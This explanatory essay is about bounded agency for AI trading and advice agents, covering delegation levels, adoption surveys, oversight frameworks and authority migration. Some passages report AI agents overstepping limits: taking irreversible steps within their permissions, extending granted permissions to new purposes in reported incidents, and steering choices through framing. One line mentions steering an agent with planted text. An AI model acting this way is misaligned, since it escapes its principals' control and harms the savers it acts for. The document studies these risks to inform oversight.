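# Bounded agency in autonomous financial systems: letting AI trade and advise while people keep the right to intervene

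## What do people hand over when an AI system trades or advises for them?

Financial firms have used computers to place trades for decades, and many private savers already leave their portfolios to software. An AI agent is a newer kind of software, built on an AI model (usually a large language model of the kind behind ChatGPT), that plans a series of steps and carries them out through tools such as a connection to a brokerage account. A person can tell such a system in ordinary English what they want and leave it to work out which shares to buy, how many and when. The person or firm the system acts for is called the principal. Bounded agency means that the system acts only within authority that people set, can see and can take back in time.

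A person can give an AI system one part of their authority over their finances without giving it the others. A single ordinary trade illustrates these parts.

### One rebalance, from goal to position

Suppose a saver has $100,000 and wants 60% of it in shares and 40% in bonds. If shares rise 25% and bonds stay flat, the portfolio will hold $75,000 of shares and $40,000 of bonds, so shares will make up about 65% of it. To get back to 60%, the saver has to move $6,000 from shares to bonds. Investors call this routine adjustment rebalancing.

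The saver first sets the goal by choosing the 60/40 split, how far the portfolio may drift from it before anyone acts (five percentage points, say), and which funds or shares are allowed. These choices shape all later decisions, and many people never revisit them.

The next step is advice, in which a person or program compares the holdings with the goal and proposes the $6,000 switch. This takes judgement as well as arithmetic, because the choice of which shares to sell affects the tax bill, and a cautious adviser might move only half the money now. At this stage the saver can accept the proposal, change it, refuse it or wait.

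An accepted proposal becomes a pair of orders. Each order specifies a security, a quantity, whether to buy or sell, and usually a condition on price. A market order takes the best price on offer, while a limit order sets the worst price the saver will accept. The saver can read an order and stop it before it goes out, with no consequence other than the delay.

At execution, the broker sends the order to an exchange or a trading firm, which finds a buyer or seller. A small market order in a heavily traded share fills in less than a second, so nobody can step in. A pension fund selling a very large holding may spread the sale over a day, and its trader can pause or cancel the unsold part, but completed sales are binding.

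Settlement, the exchange of securities for cash, happens one business day after the trade in the United States. The saver usually can't cancel the trade in that time, because they already owe the shares and exchanges void trades only in narrow cases, such as an obviously wrong price. They can keep the new position or trade out of it at the market price by then, paying trading costs a second time.

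The decisions that are easy to reverse therefore all come before execution. A system that only advises leaves most of them to the saver, while one that also sends the orders leaves only the goal and perhaps a hurried look at the result. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) divides a financial agent into four layers (data perception, reasoning, strategy generation, and execution with control). The first layer determines which information the system looks at before it proposes anything, so the saver also hands over that choice, usually without seeing it.

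### Four levels of authority

How much a principal has handed over is easier to discuss with names for the steps. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, uses four levels, with examples from several lines of business. Those for trading and wealth management are these:

| Level | Trading | Wealth management |
|---|---|---|
| Assist | Retrieve market data | Surface information |
| Recommend | Propose trades | Recommend an allocation |
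| Act with approval | Submit approved orders | Execute an approved rebalance |
| Act alone | Execute and adapt | Rebalance without asking |

Han argues that the same AI model can sit at any of the levels. A model that summarises a loan applicant's file leaves the lending decision to a human reviewer, but if the same model can refuse the loan, the bank must later be able to explain and reconstruct the refusal. The level describes what the model is permitted to do, so a better model does not move up the table unless someone moves it or fails to stop it from moving.

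A single system can be at different levels of the scheme for different stages of the same trade, so one level may not describe it fully. The program that spreads the pension fund's sale over a day chooses the time and size of each small order on its own, but it does not decide whether the fund should sell. The "act with approval" level is also broad, covering both clients who confirm every order and those who confirm only large ones.

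### Three kinds of system

People have long delegated parts of this chain to software. Gong argues that generations of financial software differ mainly in how much of it they automate, and less in how sophisticated their models are. One workable way to tell the systems apart is by what each kind selects for itself.

A rule-based trading algorithm selects very little. A programmer writes the conditions and responses, and the algorithm applies them quickly. Some algorithms only carry out a person's decision, like the program in the pension fund example. Others start trades themselves. *The Next Wave Arrives* (Quick, Colter and colleagues, 2025), a market scan for the American research centre FinRegLab, mentions trading bots that watch the market and buy or sell in certain circumstances, acting independently but within defined boundaries. In both cases, someone who reads the rules can in principle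 tell what the program will do in a given situation.

A robo-adviser takes over more of the investment process. It asks a client about aims and appetite for risk, assigns a portfolio, and decides when to rebalance, placing the orders needed to keep the portfolio near its target. The firm chooses the method for pursuing the goal set by the client's answers. The Swedish broker Nordnet runs a robo-adviser called Robosave, which puts savings into exchange-traded funds for 0.50% a year. Its competitor Avanza goes further with Avanza Sigma, in which an algorithm makes the investment decisions and buys individual shares under a strategy the client picks. Sigma is open to private-banking clients with at least a million kronor to invest, according to *Småspararna lämnar över kontrollen av aktieportföljen till AI*, an article on the business site Realtid. In both cases a licensed firm manages the money.

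People give an AI agent a goal and let it work out the steps. Han lists four abilities that separate these systems from a chatbot: they interpret a goal and break it into tasks, call outside tools and data, keep track of their progress between steps, and revise the plan. Told to "keep me near 60/40 without a big tax bill", an agent has to decide what "near" and "big" mean, look up the holdings, choose what to sell, write the orders, check whether they filled, and reconsider if they did not. The language models inside most agents also draw their output from probabilities, as Quick and colleagues explain, so the same request can lead to somewhat different results on different days.

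Quick and colleagues found financial firms using the word "agent" for co-pilots and advice chatbots that cannot take any action for the user. Surveys of "agent" adoption may therefore include such tools.

### How far firms have gone

For some years, the standard figure on autonomy in finance came from a 2024 survey of 118 financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator. Three quarters of the firms were using AI. They reported some degree of automated decision-making in 55% of their AI uses but full autonomy in only 2%, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*.

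The earlier 2% figure is now out of date, because the two authorities published a new survey on 26 October 2026. Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 completed the long version, which included the questions on agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80% of these 105 firms had deployed AI agents and a further 14% planned to within a year. About 80% had agents that support human decisions, 46% had agents that execute actions within preset rules, and 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions. About two firms (2%) had agents with broad autonomy, which can start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement.

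The 2% figure was a share of AI uses in 2024 but a share of firms in 2026, so it doesn't show that nothing changed in two years. A firm with a hundred cautious systems and one broadly autonomous agent would count in full towards the 2026 figure. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) adds that the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions changed between the surveys, and that the results describe the participating firms, not the whole sector.

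At most 9% of the 105 firms used agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes, or planned to in the coming year. Since 46% already have agents that execute something, most of that execution must involve other tasks. DIGIT's account suggests these are mainly office productivity and coding, the most common uses of agents.

Surveys from other places give different figures depending on the question. In an international survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research group, 52% of respondents reported active adoption of agentic AI. Reuters (2026) splits this into 29% running pilots and 23% further along. Hong Kong's securities regulator questioned 20 large financial groups and their 78 licensed local affiliates in July and August 2026. According to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！*, 30% used agentic AI and another 25% were piloting it, mostly for data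 retrieval, drafting, software and workflows, with some trading-related activity.

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit body, reported in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave the agents autonomy, according to CIO Dive. This means that about 58% of all the firms allow some autonomy, which is not far from the 46% in the UK whose agents execute within preset rules. The gap between the 93% and the British 2% probably has more to do with the word "broad" than with any difference between the firms.

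Companies' reported uses of AI fit the cautious reading. Sisodia (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift*, collects announcements from large institutions, nearly all of which belong at Han's first level. JPMorganChase brought 200,000 staff onto its LLM Suite, an internal tool for drafting and generating ideas, within eight months. Morgan Stanley has one assistant that searches its research reports and another that turns client meetings into notes and a draft follow-up email. Goldman Sachs has a firm-wide assistant for summaries and data analysis. Sisodia accepts these companies' own descriptions as evidence of deployment, not of results. On trading, the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), relays a *Financial Times* report of 13 November that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and the hedge fund firms Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI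 decide trades by itself.

St. Clair (2026) reports in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off,’ say their human counterparts* that human traders expect the risk of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships to keep them in work for a while. They have an obvious interest in that forecast, though for now the surveys support it.

### What brokers let private clients do

Private investors can already delegate more than most of these firms do. In May 2026 the American broker Robinhood began to let customers link an outside AI agent, such as Anthropic's Claude, to a separate investment account. The link uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to external services. According to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*, the agent can read balances, positions and order history, and can buy and sell shares on its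 own. It can use only the money that the customer has moved into its account, and the customer receives a notification for each trade. Robinhood supported portfolio rebalancing from the start, according to The Paypers' *Robinhood launches agentic trading and credit card*, so an agent could now recommend the saver's $6,000 switch and make it without them.

That version suited people who were comfortable setting up software. At the end of September, Robinhood opened a simpler one to all of its roughly 29 million customers. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the customer names the agent, picks a model from OpenAI or Anthropic and types instructions. These can be as simple as an order for $200 of Ford stock, or they can set up what Robinhood calls a Loop, which checks the market every morning and trades if certain conditions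 hold, or pursues a strategy overnight. Customers can limit how much the agent trades at a time, and can opt to give final approval before each transaction. The agent is at Han's third level when this option is on, and otherwise acts alone within a spending limit.

Over 150,000 customers had opened accounts for agents through the earlier, technical version, by Robinhood's count. Roberts also reports that agents were "transacting" on the platform nearly 30 million times a day by late September. That would be about 200 transactions per account per day, so the count may well include data requests as well as trades. Neither number measures how much money the agents control. Other firms, including eToro, Public, Coinbase and Webull, offer similar connections.

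Demand seems real, though weaker than brokers' enthusiasm suggests. The FCA commissioned a survey of more than 5,000 British bank customers in April 2026 and estimates from it that a fifth of people, equivalent to 11 million adults, are likely to use AI that acts by itself within preset goals. Fewer may go on to fund an account, since that takes more commitment than answering a survey.

Several of the largest American financial institutions restrict outside agents. The news agency 财联社, in *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限* (2026), reports that Charles Schwab, a broker with $13.3 trillion of client assets, blocks unauthorised agents that try to log in with a customer's credentials. JPMorgan does not let arbitrary outside agents into its systems, Citigroup does not let them log in to customer accounts, and Bank of America's chief executive wants a human involved in authorising any transfer out. Schwab plans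 an MCP connection through which an outside model could look up balances and investment research but not move money. A customer of both brokers could then have an agent that trades overnight at Robinhood but cannot move money at Schwab.

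## What does bounded agency require?

Bounded agency requires that a system's authority be explicit, limited, and visible, and that the people accountable for it can take it back. The mandate makes the authority explicit by stating what the system may do, with which assets, up to what limits, and until when. A saver who moves $5,000 into an agent's account and types "invest this sensibly" has set one limit, the $5,000, and left the rest of the mandate unspecified.

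No founding text defines "bounded agency", and writers on finance more often use a related term. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, a chapter on software agents that pay and trade with one another, uses "bounded autonomy" and aims for the largest set of economic actions that people can safely delegate. McCall, an executive at the payments firm Trustly, uses the same phrase for defining an agent's scope precisely so that people stay in charge at crucial decision points, according to PYMNTS's *Growth of AI Agents Puts Corporate Controls to the Test*. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, lists "bounded delegation" among the design principles for secure AI agents. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) uses a narrower term, "bounded action authority", for a fixed limit on what an agent may do in one step without human approval. Two decades earlier,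 the sociologist Karen Evans used "bounded agency" for a different idea, that past experience and social circumstances shape the choices people can make about education and work.

Savers have long handed trades to brokers and fund managers without needing a definition of bounded agency. Dykstra attributes this to safeguards that come with delegating to people and that software lacks. Contracts, licences and the threat of sanctions make a human broker responsible, whereas an agent's approval binds nobody unless someone has arranged for it to. Meetings and audits are paced for human work and cannot keep up with what agents produce. An outsider can steer an agent by planting text in something it reads, which is easier than deceiving a trained employee. And a colleague who is out of their depth will often say so, while a language model writes just as fluently when it lacks good grounds. Dykstra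 does not claim that people are safe delegates, since insider fraud is an old problem, but argues that someone has to build for software the safeguards that people already have.

### Five conditions for handing over authority

Mateescu's 2026 workshop paper, *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, gives the fullest list of what to build. It sets five conditions under which delegating to an AI system remains compatible with the user's own agency, and gives a question for assessors and a typical failure for each.

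| Condition | Question | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Can users choose which activities they delegate, and change their minds? | Authority arises from default settings or one broad consent |
| Bounded scope | Do clear limits apply? | The activity spreads beyond what the user understood |
| Intelligible oversight | Can users reconstruct what the system did and why? | Chains of delegation become too opaque to follow |
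| Contestability | Can users interrupt, revise, challenge or reverse an action? | Nobody can contest an action after execution |
| Preserved human capacities | Do users keep chances to supervise, understand and judge? | The user's involvement fades as the system runs in the background |

According to Mateescu, the purpose of a limit is to keep authority in proportion to what the user understands. A cap of $200 a day therefore serves that purpose better for an order to buy Ford shares, which any saver can understand, than for an overnight strategy that the saver could not explain. Users need to know which actions the model took, under whose authority and for what purpose, but not how it works inside.

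Contestability is harder to arrange in trading than in most of the activities Mateescu has in mind. The paper's suggested indicators include rollback procedures, but completed trades can seldom be reversed, so a saver who objects too late can usually hope only for compensation.

The condition on human capacities has the weakest evidence. Mateescu cites Gerlich's survey of 666 people, in which frequent users of AI tools scored lower on critical thinking. That is a correlation, and Mateescu concedes that the survey did not study delegation. The paper applies its framework to one product, Microsoft's Copilot Actions, and leaves open the long-term effect on users.

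None of the five conditions requires anyone to be accountable for the result. Mateescu worries about users who remain formally responsible but no longer follow what the system does, but we have to turn to an older debate about weapons for an account of who must understand the outcome and take responsibility for it.

### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and diplomats used the phrase "meaningful human control" to demand that people, not computers, decide about lethal force and bear the responsibility. The phrase lacked a worked-out meaning until Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They began with the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which a person controls an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven let that process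 include machines and derived two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, which they call tracking and tracing.

Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The test is what the system would have done if the reasons or facts had been different. One image classifier told wolves from huskies very well, but researchers found that it was relying on the snow in most of the wolf pictures. Similarly, an agent that sells shares whenever their price rises will appear to follow the saver's 60/40 rule as long as bonds stay flat. If bonds rise by the same percentage as shares, the split has not changed and the saver has no reason to sell, but the agent sells anyway.

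A system can also track the wrong layer of reasons. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), drawing on later work by Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, separates reasons close to the action, such as the intention to send this order now, from more distant ones, and notes that a system can follow the close reasons perfectly and still fail the distant ones. For example, an agent might restore the 60/40 split exactly every month for a saver who needs all the money for a flat in March and so should not hold 60% in shares.

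Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to both be able to understand its capabilities and recognize that others may rightly hold them accountable for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, and commanders who accept responsibility but overrate the weapon. The same problem arises if a vendor's engineers know that a model misprices thinly traded bonds but the portfolio manager who takes responsibility for its trades does not.

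The two accounts protect different people. Mateescu focuses on the delegating user, while Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow the relevant reasons to be those of designers or legislators, and accept that a system under meaningful human control may pursue bad goals. A trading app that served its designers' wish for more trades could arguably meet their conditions and still fail the saver. Their account also gives nobody an explicit right to take authority back. A system that tracks reasons would stop when its principal had good reason to stop it, but only if it worked as intended, and people most need the power to halt a system when it is not working as intended.

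### Four tests

Between them, the two accounts supply what is needed to state bounded agency as four tests:

- **Grant:** every power the system exercises lies within a power that someone granted.
- **Sight:** someone can see that this is so.
- **Withdrawal:** someone can withdraw the power in time.
- **Answer:** someone answers for what the system does with it.

The grant test applies to each step an agent takes. Gong asks whether every economically material step stayed inside the principal's mandate, because one instruction may set off a chain of data purchases, orders and payments. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) cites research on authenticated delegation that does not treat a user's broad intent as permission for every action that follows from it. For example, an instruction to keep a portfolio near 60/40 does not permit the agent to borrow against it.

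Software can check much of this. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) defines kinds of delegation that an access-control program can evaluate, including authority that applies only under stated conditions and authority that an agent can pass on to other agents only a fixed number of times. It adds that limiting which resources an agent can reach is easier than limiting everything it might do with them.

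The ceiling in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* works in a similar way. The agent carries out an action alone if the action's value, v, is no more than the ceiling, κ. Otherwise it sends the action to a human approver, however confident it is. The ceiling should fall as the agent's autonomy rises and as its actions become harder to undo. The total value of actions also needs a limit, because with κ at $2,000, an agent could make the saver's $6,000 switch in four steps of $1,500 without approval.

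For the sight test, Han supplies a measure called the verifiability gap. It is how far the verification that the retained evidence allows for a decision falls short of what the delegated authority calls for. The gap depends on who is checking, what standard of proof they apply and how long after the event they check. Because the gap is measured separately for each decision, a lender whose system is fair and accurate overall may still be unable to account for one loan refusal.

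The withdrawal test concerns reclaimability, the practical ability to take authority back before harm exceeds a tolerance set in advance. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, distinguishes revoking a mandate, which ends the system's right to act for someone, from shutting the system down, which ends its operation. Different parties can hold these powers. A Robinhood customer who disconnects an agent ends its authority over their account, but the model keeps running for everyone else. If the vendor switches off the model, the customer's agent stops whether or not the customer is ready.

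Having the power to stop a system does not by itself make anyone responsible for it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* places power and responsibility in separate layers. Oversight can stop an action, while governance holds an organisation accountable for it and keeps the record needed for review and repair. The answer test therefore requires a person who understands the system well enough to explain its acts, as tracing does, and an organisation that must consider complaints.

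### Three systems put to the tests

The program that spreads a pension fund's sale over a day can pass all four tests, even though the trader does not approve each order. Suppose the fund is selling a million shares and the program sends 500 orders of 2,000 shares each. With many such systems the trader could not approve each order, because, as *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) points out, a person cannot review a decision that has to happen within a second. But the fund's instruction covers only this sale, and the trader checks completed orders against the schedule. If the trader stops the program at noon, half the shares remain unsold, and little more than the order already on its way goes through. The trader and the firm answer for the result. Firms must also put automatic controls on algorithmic trading, so the trader's attention is not the only safeguard.

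That verdict holds only while the approved rules stay unchanged. According to the CFA Institute, the professional body for investment managers, a researcher at the investment firm Two Sigma altered live trading models for nearly four years without adequate oversight. The firm settled the resulting charges by the US Securities and Exchange Commission for $90 million in January 2025. The models failed the sight test because the people responsible for them did not know what they were running.

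Suppose an adviser has 90 clients, and an AI assistant drafts a trade for each of them every Monday. The adviser approves all 90 in a quarter of an hour, ten seconds apiece, without reading them. Although a person approves every trade, this arrangement meets almost none of the requirements of bounded agency. The adviser keeps formal authority, the recognised right to decide, but the assistant now has real authority, the effective control over what happens, which nobody granted it. The approval log is complete but contains no evidence that the adviser exercised judgement. Clients can still hold the adviser to account, but the adviser cannot explain trades they approved without reading.

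Several writers have described this adviser's position. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that being "in the loop" is not enough, and borrow the example of a person who pushes a button by reflex when a light goes on. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) describes a symbolic approver who lacks time, competence or authority, and Han calls such approval performative. *When Agents Act Unwatched* adds that an independent basis for judgement is missing, which extra time alone would not supply. If the adviser's screen shows only the assistant's summary, even a careful reader would be judging the assistant by its own account. Review that exists on paper but no longer changes outcomes is usually called nominal oversight.

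The adviser could come closer to bounded agency by approving fewer trades individually. They could explicitly authorize the assistant to make small trades within set limits, check the few large proposals against the client's file, and review a sample of the rest each week. The adviser would take part in fewer decisions, but the assistant's authority would match what it actually does.

An agent can have strict limits and an off switch and still be hard to replace. Suppose a company lets an agent move its spare cash each evening between a current account and three money-market funds, so that it can always pay wages and suppliers. The agent may move at most $500,000 a day and may not pay outsiders. It logs a reason for every transfer, and the finance director can switch it off from a phone. After three years, the clerks who used to do the work have left, the payment calendar exists only in the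 agent's settings, and no other supplier offers a replacement.

This agent passes the grant and sight tests, and its off switch works, but it fails on withdrawal. If the director used the switch tonight, the company might miss Friday's wages, so the director will put up with a good deal of bad behaviour first. Mateescu's condition on human capacities covers this case. So does the requirement that Alglave (2026) calls survivability in *I hope we don't do to trust what advertising has done to love*, which is that work must fall back safely to manual handling when the system fails or its state is uncertain. The company could meet this requirement without changing the agent's limits by keeping a written calendar and having a clerk do the job by hand one day a month.

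Tight limits can also leave room for a bad choice. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes agents that stay within their permissions but still violate their principal's expectations, for instance by taking an irreversible step when an equivalent reversible one was available. The cash agent would do this if it put $500,000 into a permitted fund that requires 30 days' notice for withdrawals when another paid the same rate with daily access.

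### Can an auditor check it?

An auditor might object that words such as "visible" and "in time" sound exact but leave the requirements undefined. The history of meaningful human control gives this objection some support. Three years after Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, *Meaningful human control* (2021), a paper on turning the idea into working systems, reported that nobody had yet specified the general properties needed to put tracking and tracing into practice across different settings. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* still describes the concept as relatively vague and contested in law. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people who disagree about which human reasons count may also disagree about whether a system tracks them.

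The four tests require less than that, and an auditor can run most of them. A program can compare the log of actions with the list of permissions. To test sight, the auditor can pick past decisions at random and check whether the records are enough to reconstruct them. The company with the cash agent can switch it off as a drill on an ordinary working day to find out how long the handover takes and whether the payments still go out. To test who answers for the system, the auditor can ask for a name and then interview that person about how the system works.

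Large banks seem to think they can write such requirements into procedures. In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, the international body that monitors risks to the financial system, JPMorganChase lists practices for governing agents that include traceable actions, defined authority, escalation boundaries, human override and clear human accountability. This is the bank's own account of controls it is still adapting, so it shows that the requirements can be written down but gives little evidence of how well they work.

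An auditor can check whether a firm set a tolerance for losses and could take back control before losses exceeded it, but still has no neutral way to say what the tolerance should have been. The auditor also can't tell from the tests whether the mandate expresses what the saver really needs, which is what went wrong for the saver with the flat to buy. The principal has to set the tolerance and state those needs. If the file contains no tolerance, the auditor can record a failure without guessing a figure.

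### Does useful autonomy break it?

Another objection is that the condition defeats the purpose of having an agent. If the system must ask before every act, it saves its principal little work, but if it can act without asking, it seems to be outside the principal's control.

The dispute over weapons was about the same question. Asaro and others held that a human operator must decide on each attack close to the time it happens. Roorda replied that commanders keep control if they follow proper procedures in choosing when and where to deploy the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda in principle, arguing that control need not be direct or close in space and time. But they doubt that existing procedures are enough, since commanders may not understand the systems well enough to follow the procedures properly. The pension fund's program fits their view of control, because the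 trader controls it by choosing the sale, the schedule and the limits, and by remaining able to stop it.

Mateescu likewise says that limits on scope are not meant to eliminate autonomy, and Gong sees bounded autonomy as what makes agents economically useful, because institutions will delegate more once they can trust the boundaries. The safe amount of freedom varies within a single task. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) single out reversibility in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind. They place executing a trade among the irreversible acts that need stricter safeguards than drafting an email. An agent could then research and draft all night without supervision but face a low limit on each order it sends.

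A more serious difficulty arises when many agents work together. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that accountability breaks down in a group of people and agents once the agents' autonomy passes a threshold. Its model of a trading desk has ten people and eight agents running correlated strategies. The shortest loop that joins people and agents has three members, which puts the threshold at 1 − 1/3, or about 0.667. The desk's combined autonomy score is 0.621, about 0.046 below the threshold. These scores are model inputs, so a real bank could not use them to find its own threshold. If the argument is right, though, a bank could give several agents a little more freedom, each within a mandate that looks reasonable, and end up with a desk for which nobody can properly be held accountable.

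## How does authority pass to the system without anyone deciding it should?

Authority migration is the gradual shift of real authority from people to a system while formal authority stays with the people. The adviser who approves 90 trades in 15 minutes has reached the end of this process. Well before language models existed, economists developed a theory about managers and their staff that explains how one person can have the right to decide while another controls the decisions.

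### Why a boss accepts proposals she could refuse

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, describe a large company where shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often accept whatever the divisions propose. Those above the divisions could refuse, but they know less about the projects than the people proposing them.

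Their model has a principal and a subordinate who choose one project or none. At first neither knows which projects are good, but each can put effort into finding out. The principal succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e, and raising either probability takes more and more effort as it approaches certainty. If the principal finds out, she picks the project she prefers, whatever the subordinate recommends. If only the subordinate finds out, the principal accepts the recommendation, because choosing blindly could be much worse. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority.

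The principal's favourite project earns her B. The subordinate's favourite earns her αB on average, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well their interests match. Before the cost of her effort, she can expect:

E × B + (1 − E) × e × αB

Suppose B is $1,000, α is 0.8 and e is 0.9. If the principal learns enough to judge half the proposals (E = 0.5), she expects $860, and the subordinate's choice prevails 45% of the time. If she becomes busy and E falls to 0.1, she expects $748, and the subordinate's choice prevails 81% of the time, even though her right to decide hasn't changed.

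The principal keeps investigating until the marginal cost of raising E equals (1 − αe) × B. In the example this is $280, so each extra percentage point of E is worth $2.80. If the subordinate always has a proposal (e = 1) and it is nearly as good for the principal as her own choice (α = 0.98), an extra percentage point is worth only 20 cents. A sensible principal will therefore check a good subordinate less than a mediocre one.

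Overload has a similar effect. When one principal supervises several subordinates, the burden of her effort depends on the total across all of them. In the model, if the quality of the proposals stays the same, she does the same total amount of checking however many arrive. An adviser who properly understands 18 of 30 proposals a week would still understand about 18 if the number rose to 90, so the share would fall from 60% to 20%.

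In one version of the model, the principal investigates only after she receives a proposal, and each day of delay reduces her profit. She then investigates less carefully when the opportunity is shorter-lived, and if α is high enough, she accepts the proposal without investigating.

### Where software differs from a subordinate

Most of this carries over to an AI assistant. The argument assumes that the proposer knows more than the person deciding and that checking takes that person time, but it doesn't assume that the proposer has ambitions of its own. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI decision support, adds that a system can gain real authority by choosing which options a manager sees and how it frames the trade-offs between them. An adviser may pick one of three portfolios on a screen, but the assistant has already ruled out every portfolio not shown.

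Aghion and Tirole's argument about effort does not apply to AI. In their model, a subordinate works harder when the boss interferes less, so the boss gets something in return for losing control. They conclude that a firm should always take on somewhat more staff than the boss can comfortably supervise. A language model does not search harder because it expects nobody to overrule it. A firm that stops checking saves time, but it can't count on better proposals to make up for the lost control.

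The model also assumes that a subordinate who has learned nothing admits it and recommends doing nothing. An uninformed principal can then safely accept a proposal, because its existence is evidence that someone has done the work. A language model will usually produce a proposal whether or not it has good grounds, so its proposals are weaker evidence of work, and accepting all of them is riskier than it would be under the model's assumption.

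It is less clear whether software has interests of its own. Tomašev and colleagues think that most current agents, though they may pursue the wrong goal, arguably have no hidden agenda. They expect this to change as agents come to act for many different people and for one another. The company behind the agent does have interests. A broker that earns money on each trade would benefit from an assistant that recommends frequent trading, and the client would see only the recommendations.

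Finally, a human subordinate stays roughly the same person. Aghion and Tirole suggest that a boss learns to monitor her staff over time, so her control may grow if the firm does not expand too fast. An adviser can also learn how an AI assistant behaves, but has to start again when the provider replaces the underlying model. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) notes that theories of delegation largely predate organisations in which an adaptive, probabilistic model makes some of the decisions. It proposes adjusting the model's authority continuously as evidence about the model comes in. Authority would still shift over time, but under a policy that somebody had chosen.

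### How investors respond to software

Experiments show that people readily let software influence their investments. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 employed adults in South Korea to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products. Each participant then received one of two fixed AI recommendations at random and could revise the allocation. Of all participants, 81% revised it, and 95% of those moved towards the recommendation, typically about halfway.

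About 77% of the participants therefore ended up closer to advice that had been picked for them at random. The random draw changed their expected return and risk but made no detectable difference to their Sharpe ratio, a standard measure of return for the risk taken. Adding a short rationale did not detectably change how far people followed the advice. The money was hypothetical and each person received only one recommendation, so the experiment can't show the effect of a year of weekly advice. It does show that software can gain some control with a single recommendation, while people still give their own judgement a good deal of weight.

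Holzmeister, Holmén and colleagues (2019), in *Delegation Decisions in Finance*, studied people who could hand over the whole decision. They recruited 550 members of the Swedish public as clients and 408 finance professionals. Everyone made 25 investment decisions, dividing 100 kronor among two or five assets whose payoffs depended on a coin toss. The clients could then replace their own decisions with an agent's. Depending on the group, the agent was an algorithm, a professional whose pay was aligned with the client's interests, or a professional paid a fixed amount.

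Clients delegated most often to the algorithm and least often to the professional on a fixed payment. They were more likely to delegate if they trusted the agent or tended to shift blame onto others, and less likely if they made good decisions themselves. *Motives for Delegating Financial Decisions* (2023) reports a separate experiment in which participants' behaviour also confirmed that shifting blame is an important motive. Clients who hand over decisions are therefore disproportionately those least able to check them, and some value not having made the decision. However, all of these clients chose openly to delegate. The experiments help explain why few people resist when authority starts to pass to the system, but that process takes months and happens inside firms.

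### Limits that only widen

Firms can give a system more authority by loosening its limits. The CFA Institute blog post *When AI Trades, Who Is Responsible?* (2026) calls the wider pattern "governance drift", in which a system's autonomy gradually expands while oversight stays the same. Managers widen a parameter because it causes too many overrides, and never tighten it again. They extend the system to new uses because it seems to work. Committees that used to challenge proposals look at dashboards instead, and staff start to assume the outputs are correct.

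This pattern may arise because a limit that is too tight annoys someone every day, by holding up trades and sending staff messages they have to answer, while a limit that is too loose bothers nobody until a loss occurs. Nearly all requests to change limits are therefore requests to loosen them, and a manager who grants only the reasonable ones will still loosen the limits year after year. The post suggests that investment committees should regularly review how often an agent operates close to its limits and where people have overridden it, which would give them some reason to tighten limits as well.

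The post supports its claim with one case, Two Sigma, and the FCA's 2025 review of algorithmic trading firms, which found outdated policies, unclear accountability and insufficient testing. Those findings show that oversight had fallen behind at some firms, but not that the systems' limits had widened. *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier* (Holmström, 2026) argues, also without measurements, that the same drift occurs in office work, where the level of doubt at which a system must consult a person gradually rises.

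### New uses and old permissions

Holmström's main example is a customer-service team that answers billing questions. At first an AI system drafts replies and a person sends them. Then someone adds a one-click send button, or lets the system update the customer's record, or allows it to close "routine" cases by itself. Together these changes move the system from advising to acting, though each one looks like a software improvement. Holmström wants managers to treat each change as a new decision to authorise the system, with new evidence for that task.

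The evidence has to be fresh because a system that does one task well may do badly at the next. Holmström relies on a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with management consultants. GPT-4 improved the consultants' speed and quality on some tasks but made them less often correct on another that was beyond its abilities. Rebalancing portfolios well is therefore only weak evidence that an assistant can plan a client's retirement withdrawals, even though both tasks use the same data and appear on the same screen.

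The best count of such extensions comes from reported failures. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) searched 3,754 records in two public databases of AI incidents for agents and kept 695 incidents in which a deployed system had failed a person who used or encountered it. It sorted these into 12 kinds of failure, with some incidents counted under more than one. In 44 of the 695 (about 6%), permission that a user had given for one purpose had gradually extended to others. The system was acting largely on its own in 28 of these and working closely with a user in 16.

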